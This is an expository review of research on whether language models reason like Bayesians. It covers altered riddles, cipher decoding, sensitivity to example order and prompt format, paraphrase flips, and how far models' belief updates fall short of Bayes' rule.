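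Some responses do show this kind of reasoning. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles, with details changed so that the stock answer no longer fits. In one variant, three ants at the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can never meet head-on. Models still gave the original answer, a 75% chance of collision. One wrote that it took the phrase to mean that each ant picks a direction at random. A human reader might also suspect a mistake, because the phrase is odd.

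The best models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly but got many of the variants wrong. Of the six closed models, o3 did best, with 59.7% of the variants correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.3%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.3%) and GPT-4o (29.5%). Of the open models, Qwen 2.5 did best with 49.7%, 20 points above GPT-4o, although it has only 7 billion weights. It was followed by Phi 4 (32.2%), Llama 3.1 (30.9%), InternLM (26.8%) and Mistral (22.1%).

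Some answers marked wrong in this test are not clear failures. In another variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald, which explains the dry fur but not how the dog got across.

When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told the open models not to use memorised solutions or make assumptions about missing information, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points. The instruction also gave steps for solving and checking the problem, which may account for some of the gain.

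Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, ran a more direct test of the defence that models treat the edits as misprints. They added conditions that changed the answers to contest mathematics problems, and kept only the problems that remained valid. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 29.6% on the 34 problems from one contest. When the researchers told it that the question contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the conditions as written, its accuracy was 36.0%, 37.5% or 42.6%, depending on the wording. The margins of error were 6 to 8 points, so only the largest gain is fairly clear. Treating edits as misprints may explain some of the errors, but the model still failed on most of the problems when told there were no misprints.

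The models also treated some conditions as mistakes when this was hard to justify. One puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs), but a model dismissed the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In another puzzle, a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, and a model changed this to temporarily infertile so that it could use the familiar Fibonacci sequence. Neither condition is likely to have been written by mistake, so a Bayesian with sensible beliefs about mistakes would have accepted both.

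### When only one output can be right

Familiar text also has an advantage in tasks that, unlike riddles, leave no room for interpretation. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. Shifting each letter back decodes the message regardless of its content. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

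The researchers had predicted this from Bayes' rule, treating each possible decoded text as a candidate solution and the coded message as the evidence. More common texts have higher priors. The prior doesn't affect a perfect decoder's answer, because only one text could have produced the coded message and every other text has a likelihood of zero. A trained network only approximates the likelihood, so it gives some wrong texts a likelihood above zero, and the prior can then affect which text it chooses.

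Suppose a network's approximate likelihood favours the correct text over a wrong one by 1,000 to 1. The correct text wins if the two are equally common, but if the wrong one is a million times as common, it wins by 1,000 to 1. GPT-4 made errors of this kind on a rarer cipher, with a shift of 12. For example, when the hidden message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

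McCoy and colleagues claim that language models should behave as if they computed a prior and a likelihood, because of what training rewards, but not that the models actually compute them. They also predicted that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the output. When GPT-4 encoded messages instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21% for ordinary sentences and 11% for improbable ones, a much smaller gap than in decoding.

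The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 did better on the 13-place shift, which is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers, than on a 2-place shift, which is about 60 times rarer. This effect is harder to interpret because a common task may have a higher prior, but the network has also had more practice at it and may have learned its likelihood more accurately. McCoy and colleagues attribute the effect to practice.

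Their argument also applies to altered riddles. The stock answer is common in text, and the network has had little training on versions where that answer is wrong, so it may estimate the likelihood poorly there. If so, the remedy is to improve that estimate, for example by giving the model more time to work on the question.

### What extended reasoning changes

Fascendini and colleagues report that no response in their study used extended reasoning (a long trace before the answer). They turned it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on default settings.

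Jang and colleagues compared the same models with extended reasoning on and off. They used 80 altered puzzles and sampled 16 responses to each.

| Model | Correct with extended reasoning off | Correct with extended reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Extended reasoning made three of the four models much worse and left the other unchanged. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning. The 80 puzzles came from only ten originals, so one or two originals could strongly affect the averages.

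The models usually took the altered conditions into account at first but later reverted to the familiar solution. Qwen3-32B's early reasoning reflected the conditions in 96% of responses, as judged by another language model, yet only 37% of its final answers were right. To check this, Jang and colleagues cut off the same model's reasoning after 2,000 tokens on the contest problems. Accuracy on the altered versions rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

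Longer reasoning therefore helped the model on hard familiar problems but led it away from the right answer on altered ones. This is hard to reconcile with ideal Bayesian inference, which would not shift towards the familiar answer as the reasoning continued.

Other studies seem to show that reasoning helps. In the puzzles of Malek and colleagues, o3 solved 74.2% of the easy versions, more than any other model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that "thinking" raised accuracy on their variants from 29.5% to 59.7% for OpenAI's models, from 48.3% to 58.4% for Google's and from 46.3% to 54.4% for Anthropic's. But these figures come from comparing different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, which differ in more than their use of reasoning. The comparison by Jang and colleagues is better evidence about reasoning itself, although it covers only a few models from early 2025.

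Reasoning helps more clearly when the right answer takes some calculation. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated the cipher test on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable ones, far more than GPT-4 in both cases. It also wrote more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. The effect of task frequency was weaker than in earlier models, and in sorting it appeared only when the researchers made the task harder.

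The effect of output probability did not clearly shrink. The gap between probable and improbable messages in the log odds of a correct answer was about 1.9 for GPT-4 and 2.6 for o1-preview, but the comparison is rough because the two studies may not have grouped messages in the same way. The additive form of Bayes' rule predicts this result if reasoning improves the likelihood by a similar factor for every message. Accuracy would then rise for all messages, while the prior would keep its influence.

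Long reasoning may affect ciphers and altered puzzles differently because they are difficult in different ways. Decoding a message takes many small steps, and a model that writes them out can estimate the likelihood more accurately. In an easy puzzle, the altered condition is clear on first reading, so long reasoning adds little and gives the model more chances to fall back on a familiar solution. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by varying the amount of calculation in otherwise similar altered puzzles.

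### How much of the effect remains

Larger models are not reliably better at avoiding the familiar answer when it is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on altered riddles, though it did much better on the genuine ones. *MedEinst* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical diagnosis, using cases where subtle evidence pointed away from the diagnosis a model would first give. It found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more accurate models on ordinary cases, but it gave that first diagnosis despite the evidence at a rate of 60.9%, more often than less capable models. The paper attributes this to stronger priors, which fits the riddle results, but retrieval could also explain the pattern.

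Familiarity doesn't always have this effect. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles about what people know about each other's knowledge, some with classic stories and some with new ones. Most models did well on the standard forms even when the wording changed substantially, but they struggled when the characters' situations differed and the solution took several steps of reasoning. Some models did better with the classic stories, some with the new ones, and the rest showed no meaningful difference. When the story changes but the underlying logic stays the same, the solution a model knows still works, so a model can succeed on these puzzles and still fail on altered riddles.

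The more recent *MemoReason* (September 2026) tested nine models' reasoning about documents before and after the researchers replaced the people and things in them with fictitious ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious documents. When the answers stayed the same, only three did. Knowledge from training therefore still affects answers that a model should take from the given text. But none of these documents was a well-known puzzle with a stock answer, so the result cannot show how often models would give such an answer to an altered puzzle.

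The most recent models with known results on altered riddles are from early 2026. The effect was still large in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which got more than half of the altered riddles wrong, but much smaller in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 14% wrong. It is unknown how much of the effect remains in models released since mid-2026, with or without extended reasoning.

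## Reordering and rewording: edits that carry no evidence

A model that repeats the old answer to an altered riddle gives too little weight to an edit that matters. Models also make the opposite mistake, changing their answers when someone shuffles the examples in a prompt or rephrases a question. An exact Bayesian would not change its forecast after an irrelevant edit, so these flips are the most direct evidence against the Bayesian account, provided that the edits carry no evidence.

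### Order and prediction with a coin

If a forecaster starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely and then sees seven heads in ten tosses, Laplace's rule puts the probability of another head at 8/12, or about 67%. The rule uses only the counts, so the order of the tosses makes no difference. The forecaster treats the tosses as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same results has the same probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that under mild conditions anyone who treats an endless series of tosses as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias.

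The eleventh toss will change the forecast, but the forecaster can't predict in which direction on average. A one would raise it to 9/13 and a zero would lower it to 8/13. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3,

which is the present forecast. This is the martingale property. It also implies that the forecast for the twentieth toss, with the nine before it still unseen, is 67%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same rule to opinions: a good Bayesian who now thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely shouldn't be able to predict that the next model's release will make it seem much likelier.

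The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability, so a model can pass a martingale test even if its predictions depend on the order of the data. For example, a forecaster could start at a 50% probability of a 1, then move a fifth of the way towards 100% after each 1 and towards 0% after each 0. Its expected future forecast always equals its current forecast, but it gives 48% after a 1 and then a 0, and 52% after a 0 and then a 1.

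### How often a large swing should happen

The martingale property also limits how often a Bayesian should expect to change its mind. Let p be the present probability of an answer and r the chance that it ever climbs to q. If the Bayesian stops collecting evidence at the moment the probability reaches q, the average probability at the end must still be p. The cases that reach q contribute at least r × q to this average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. It follows that

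r ≤ p/q.

A Bayesian that assigns an answer a probability of 1% should therefore think there is at most a 2% chance that this probability will ever reach 50%. This bound is calculated from the Bayesian's own beliefs, so if they are badly wrong, such reversals may be common in practice.

The same arithmetic applies to rewording. If an answer's average probability is 1% across all the ways someone might phrase the question, weighted by how likely the Bayesian thinks each phrasing is, then the phrasings that raise it to 50% or more can have a total weight of at most 2%. Treating phrasing as evidence could therefore explain frequent swings of this size under ordinary phrasings only if the model gave those phrasings a very low total probability, which is hard to believe of a network that learned by predicting how people write.

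Repeated swings are even harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, only as much as its uncertainty falls. The paper measures movement as the squared change in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). A Bayesian that starts at 50% therefore has an expected total movement of at most 0.25, however much evidence it sees. A single swing from 20% to 80% is a movement of 0.36. One such swing is only weak evidence against Bayesian updating, because the limit applies to the average, but a model that keeps swinging without becoming more certain is very unlikely to be updating as a Bayesian would.

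### Testing language models on coins and patients

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property as a test. They describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The trial is designed so that the order of the patients carries no information. If the model's average prediction for a patient changes after it has filled in results for others, it is treating its own made-up results as new evidence.

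The martingale property held for any model in the forking experiments described earlier because it concerned a single event, the final answer. Falck and colleagues compare different events, such as the next patient's result and that of a patient much further down the list. Only a model that treats the patients as interchangeable must give these events equal probabilities.

The researchers gave each model a set of observations and had it continue the data many times. They checked whether the average value stayed the same along the continuation, and whether each value was as closely related to distant later values as to nearer ones. They then ran an actual Bayesian model through the same procedure and recorded the range containing 95% of its results. The language models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tests, GPT-4.

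| Data | Observed | Continued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a one | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two coins |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed |

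GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian forecast in other settings with bell-curve data. Another test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as they saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

An unusual prior over the coin's bias would not explain the failures. After 50 tosses the data outweigh any reasonable prior, and when Falck and colleagues tried a very different one, the Bayesian range moved by only about 0.0001. Accumulated errors are a better explanation for the failures on long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The researchers kept most continuations short and removed outliers for this reason,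 so the failures on numbers drawn from a bell curve and on patient records are stronger evidence against Bayesian behavior.

A model might also give weight to hypotheses under which order matters, such as a coin whose bias drifts or a person inventing a sequence that looks random, since the internet has examples of both. A Bayesian with these hypotheses would fail the tests even if it updated correctly. The results therefore rule out only exact Bayesian inference that treats the data as independent draws, as a statistician would. On the coins, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the larger GPT-3. The researchers suggest that the later training of chat assistants may be responsible, and the loss argument for Bayesian forecasts doesn't cover that training.

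### Putting a price on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models break these rules, but argue that a forecaster should be judged by its log loss and that dependence on order matters only as far as it raises that loss. In the 2026 version of the paper, five of the six authors list the company Hassana Labs as their affiliation.

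Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's forecasts over all orders. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J.

The left side is the extra loss from using one order picked at random. The first term on the right is the extra loss that remains after averaging the forecasts over orders. J is the loss due to ordering, which is never negative and is zero only if order doesn't change the forecast. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 50% and the model forecasts 60% for half of the orders and 40% for the rest. Its average forecast equals the Bayesian one, so the whole extra loss of 0.029 bits is due to ordering.

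Chlon and colleagues measured the extra loss on coin data for two versions of Qwen2.5. After 256 tosses, the model with 7 billion weights had an extra loss of 0.020 bits, and the model with 14 billion had 0.011 bits. For comparison, forecasting 58% when the right figure is 50% loses about 0.019 bits. In a companion test that averaged the forecasts over several orders, the extra loss was only 0.002 and 0.001 bits, which suggests that most of the extra loss came from order.

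After 256 tosses, the proportion of ones so far is almost the same as the Bayesian forecast, so a forecaster can do well without being Bayesian. The researchers therefore also compared the models with a simple frequentist predictor, which uses this proportion as its forecast. After four ones in four tosses, it gives a zero no chance, whereas the Bayesian reference gives it 10%. With four tosses, the models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequentist ones by 0.13 and 0.15 bits, but with 256 the difference vanished. The models were about equally close to Laplace's rule, which is also Bayesian. This is good evidence that the models don't simply use the proportion as their forecast, but any sensible way of smoothing the counts would pass the same test.

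The paper also traces the order dependence to the positional encoding, a signal transformers normally receive that marks where each token stands in the text. Restarting the position count at each example in Qwen2.5-7B cut the variance of its forecasts across orders 21-fold and raised its loss only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, so a model can't always do without positions.

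Without positional encoding, small transformers trained from scratch on coin tosses gave the same forecasts for every order of the tosses, apart from rounding error, because they had no other information about order. With any of four standard encodings, the forecasts varied with order, but the variance was at most about a millionth, compared with five thousandths in Qwen2.5-7B. If the two measurements are comparable, positional encoding makes order dependence possible, but most of the effect in Qwen2.5-7B comes from what it learned from text, where order usually matters.

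### Why a small average loss leaves room for flips

Chlon and colleagues concede that their models are not exact Bayesian predictors and that some order effects are harmful. They prove that large, persistent order effects must raise the loss, because the average squared difference between the forecasts for two orders is at most twice the extra loss in nats. This limit still allows many flips, since an extra loss of 0.020 bits permits typical differences of up to 17 percentage points.

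Log loss is also a poor detector of flips. If two answers are equally likely, moving a model's probability for one of them from 49% to 51% reverses its top answer, yet either forecast has an expected loss only 0.0003 bits above the minimum. Large errors on rare inputs, such as altered riddles, also have little effect on the average loss. A model that gives 1% to an answer that should get 99% loses about 6.5 extra bits, but if this happens on one input in a thousand, it adds only 0.0065 bits to the average, which is less than either of the gaps on coin data.

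Coin tosses are also an unusually easy case, with two possible answers and a known Bayesian forecast. When Qwen2.5-7B continued noisy linear data, its gap from the Bayesian forecast was 0.77 bits after four examples and 0.13 bits after 100. For an open question, nobody knows the Bayesian forecast, so researchers can estimate the loss due to ordering but not the rest of the loss. The loss due to ordering varies widely across tasks and models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over orders reduced the loss by 0.0023 nats per question. On factual questions with several passages of evidence, shuffling the passages and averaging reduced it by 0.104 nats per token, but by only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

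### Example order and prompt format

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu and colleagues (2021) changed only the order of the examples in a prompt. According to the summary in *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), good orders gave nearly the best results then known, while bad ones left models close to guessing. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied the format instead. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that their subtle format changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread in accuracy was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4, so the extreme figures are not typical.

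More recent models show smaller order effects on average. Li and colleagues tested open models with up to 27 billion weights, along with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, on ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 against 2.0). The order effect is modest, but its similar size is awkward for a Bayesian account, because reordering the same examples should add no evidence, whereas changing them does change the evidence.

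Format can still have a large effect. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 18 to 29 points in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. GPT-4o scored 79% with an at sign and 33% with a question mark, while guessing would give 25%. Its average across separators was 69%, so most of them did little harm. A Llama model with 70 billion weights was no more robust than one with 8 billion.

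Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid scoring programs often reject correct answers in an unexpected format. When another language model judged the answers, scores and rankings were much more stable. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this with 140,000 responses from four models, in which differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the program could read the answer. But *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that using a judge only moves the problem, since the judge also has a prompt. The paper cites a study of twelve judges whose bias was strongest when the two answers being compared were close in quality, as the log-odds arithmetic would predict.

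Scoring is unlikely to explain every case. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculating flows in an electrical grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 0.26 with the best prompt format and 0.79 with the worst, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's barely changed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave models legal classification tasks with a standard prompt containing examples. GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five of them, while two Claude models scored at least 87% on all five. With a simpler prompt and no examples, GPT-5.4 got 143 of 154 cases right on one task, so it could do the task even though its results with the longer prompt suggested otherwise.

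### Flips that cancel out

Average accuracy can hide most of the flips. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, and average accuracy mostly differed by less than five points. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and any that failed automatic checks of meaning were discarded. People who compared about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both versions asked the same thing. Decoding was deterministic, so random sampling could not cause the flips.

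On a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across all wordings. Yet the two methods gave different verdicts (right, wrong or not attempted) on 13.9% of the questions. On school mathematics problems, they differed on 3.1%. In the most extreme case, a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion weights had the same accuracy on one test under both methods, although 23% of the verdicts changed. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, and extended reasoning also helped.

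If many answers are nearly tied, small random shifts would tip some the right way and others the wrong way, leaving average accuracy about the same. Faghih and colleagues recorded answers but not probabilities, so their data can't distinguish these small shifts from large swings in confident answers. Shifts of a few points near a tie would be consistent with a nearly Bayesian forecaster with a little noise, but frequent swings from 1% to 50% would not.

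Rewording questions by rules of logic gives similar results. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) restated questions by, for example, replacing "if A then B" with "if not B then not A". GPT-5.4 got both the original and this version right in 93.8% of cases, compared with 98.7% for a simple change to the passive voice. These scores count a question as a failure even if the model got both versions wrong, so they understate its consistency.

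The newest models are more reliable, but not completely. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four very similar, easy questions and put each question to 18 models six times. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, and its chance of getting all four questions in a group right four times each was 92.4% on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0% on the same two measures. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the other half from answers that varied between identical runs. This variation would occur without any edit, so a study of rewording needs repeated runs or deterministic decoding.

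These groups do not isolate the effect of irrelevant edits, because the variants could have different answers, the researchers kept only questions that had made some model fail, and most of the errors involved reading images. In 8% of the wrong responses, the models answered the familiar version of an altered question or accepted a false premise, so the failure seen with altered riddles still occurs in models from late 2026.

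### Whether wording can be evidence

A defender of the Bayesian account can still question whether these edits were uninformative, because a text's wording gives some evidence about who wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that current models can often detect from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. An AI wrote the paraphrases that Faghih and colleagues used, so the new wording may have carried evidence about authorship even though the meaning was unchanged.

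A question's wording can be evidence about its author, and that could legitimately change a model's prediction. A model trained only to continue text should assign a higher probability to mistakes after a carelessly written question, because careless writers tend to give worse answers. The argument is weaker for a chat assistant, whose task is to answer correctly whoever is asking. If the question is about a date, for example, its wording is hardly evidence about what the date is.

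Wording can also indicate the task. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) presented the same constraint problem in formal terms and in the language of biology. Claude Opus 4.8 found the best solution in every formal case but in only 38 of 48 cases with neutral biological wording. A biologist might bring background knowledge to the biological version and reasonably discount a constraint that seems implausible, so the model had some reason to treat it as a different question. Similarly, a question mark between examples might suggest that the text isn't a list of solved problems. When Su and colleagues named the separator in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU rose by 14 points, as one would expect if the model had been unsure how to read the prompt.

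Models that learned from similar text often respond differently to the same wording, although they should mostly respond alike if wording worked as evidence in this way. On the electrical grid, one format more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's error but gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 its best result. Su and colleagues report that in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the best order of examples often did not carry over from one model to another. In the biology study, the change of wording affected the three Claude models more than the three GPT models. Kelly and colleagues found many models failing on the same variant of a question, but that variant may have been harder. The differences between models suggest that many of these flips come from quirks of the particular network rather than from evidence in the wording.

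Models are often wrong about their own flips, so asking them doesn't resolve the question. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When shown both versions and asked whether the edit would change their answer, both models said no.

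## Whether language models revise their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires

When an edit carries evidence, Bayes' rule determines how far and in which direction a model's probabilities should move. To check the size of the change, researchers need a prior and a likelihood obtained independently of it.

### Updates compared with the model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measure the prior, likelihood and posterior using the model's probabilities on three separate prompts. In an example about novelists, the prior is the probability the model gives to "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability it gives to "subtle irony" after the same sentence completed with Jane Austen and followed by "I prefer reading". The posterior is the probability it gives to "Jane Austen" when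 the remark about irony comes before the sentence about authors.

For two authors c₁ and c₂ and a remark x, the researchers compare

expected update = log [p(x|c₁) / p(x|c₂)]

observed update = log [p(c₁|x) / p(c₂|x)] − log [p(c₁) / p(c₂)].

Bayes' rule makes these equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over many pairs and remarks.

Suppose a model starts with Dickens twice as probable as Austen and gives the remark "subtle irony" four times the probability after Austen's name as after Dickens's. By Bayes' rule, the remark should make Austen twice as probable as Dickens. If the model only makes the two equally probable, it has made half the required change in log odds. The table adds two more invented remarks.

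| Likelihood ratio for Austen over Dickens | Expected update | Observed update |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| 1/9 | −2.20 | −1.10 |

Every update here is half the right size, yet the correlation is a perfect 1 because correlation ignores scale. The error appears in the slope of observed against expected updates, which is 0.5. This is equivalent to taking the square root of each Bayes factor, so evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 changes the odds only tenfold. A familiar reading favored by 99 to 1 would remain the more probable one after any edit with a Bayes factor below 9,801 against it.

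Imran and colleagues tested models from five families on 6,460 combinations of classes, remarks and preceding conversation. The table lists one of the smaller and one of the larger models from each family.

| Model | Weights, in billions | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 64% |
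| Pythia | 12 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Falcon 3 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

The coefficient rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.91. But every model changed its probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires. Even at the best slope, 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 100 multiplies them by only about 9. The shortfall was largest for improbable remarks. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also lower the slope, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

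The researchers also considered scoring models by the average squared gap between expected and observed updates, but a model that gave every word the same probability would get a perfect score because both updates would be zero. They suspect that an error measure of this kind explains why an earlier study found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The coefficient avoids this problem but does not measure the size of updates, so the slope is needed as well.

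The test also depends on word order. A prior multiplied by a likelihood gives the probability of a text that names the author first, while the posterior comes from a text with the remark first. Apart from the linking phrases, which the researchers supplied, the gap between the two updates is

log [p(x, then c₁) / p(c₁, then x)] − log [p(x, then c₂) / p(c₂, then x)].

The gap is zero only if reversing the order changes the probability of the text by the same factor for both authors. Human text may not meet this condition, so even a perfect predictor of it could score below 1. The models were trained only to continue text, and none had more than about 15 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to large chat assistants.

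*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coefficient to games where a model must work out its opponent's strategy. The models' updates were roughly Bayesian at first, but the coefficient fell as the games went on.

Asking chat models to state their probabilities can make the test too easy. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude stated posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior, so a model could pass by giving extreme answers throughout.

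### Coins: a wrong prior or a wrong update

Researchers can calculate the correct update for coin flips. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models sequences that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The candidate solutions are a fair coin and a fixed pattern. Each flip that fits the pattern has probability 1/2 under the coin and 1 under the pattern, so it doubles the odds of the pattern. If the pattern starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, its probability rises to 3% after five matching flips, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen.

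GPT-3.5 changed its behaviour in a similar way. It was confident that a sequence was random when there were few flips, but past some length it quickly became confident that the sequence was not random. This happened with all nine patterns tested, though at different lengths. One version of the model also switched sharply from writing random-looking flips to continuing the pattern.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the sharp switches as evidence that the model acts on its most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over several. The switches are only weak evidence for this, because by the arithmetic above, a Bayesian that averages would also go from 3% to 97% within ten flips. A better test would compare the width of the observed switch with the width expected under averaging.

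When asked to write random coin flips, GPT-3.5 produced fewer long runs than a fair coin would, as people do when they commit the gambler's fallacy. A simple rule that steers the average of recent flips back towards the target explained part of this. If the model also judges sequences by assuming that random flips contain few long runs, it should treat a long run as stronger evidence of a pattern than someone who assumes a fair coin would. Researchers who assume a fair coin in their analysis could therefore mistake the model's unusual likelihood for a failure to follow Bayes' rule.

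When the prompt gave the chance of tails as 50%, most sequences simply alternated between heads and tails, but at 49% or 51% they did not. A one-point change in the coin's stated bias is far too small to explain this difference, but the model may associate "50%" with a different kind of text.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the prior separately by giving small open models 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", with no earlier flips. Every model favoured heads. Even when told how often the coin landed heads, models without chat training generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Chat versions used this information somewhat better.

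Example flips improved the forecasts more than descriptions did. Three flips brought the forecasts noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, but even 100 did not remove the error. To study the updates, the researchers used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. They compared the forecasts with α/(α + β), where α and β are running counts of heads and tails. Before adding each new flip, they multiplied both counts by a constant γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian rule for a coin with a fixed bias, and lowering γ gives old flips less weight.

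The ordinary rule did not fit, and the best values of γ ranged from 0.31 for a small Gemma chat model to 0.91 for a Mistral one. In a long sequence, the counts add up to about 1/(1 − γ), so the models' forecasts relied on the equivalent of between 1.4 and 11 flips. At γ = 0.31, the latest flip accounts for 69% of the forecast.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the errors came mainly from poor priors and that the updates were broadly Bayesian. Their results don't support such a favourable reading of the updates. A Bayesian reasoner that expected the coin's bias to change would discount old flips, but it would rely on just the last one or two only if it expected the bias to change almost constantly. A poor prior also can't explain why three flips outweighed an explicit statement of the bias, unless the model had reason to distrust the statement.

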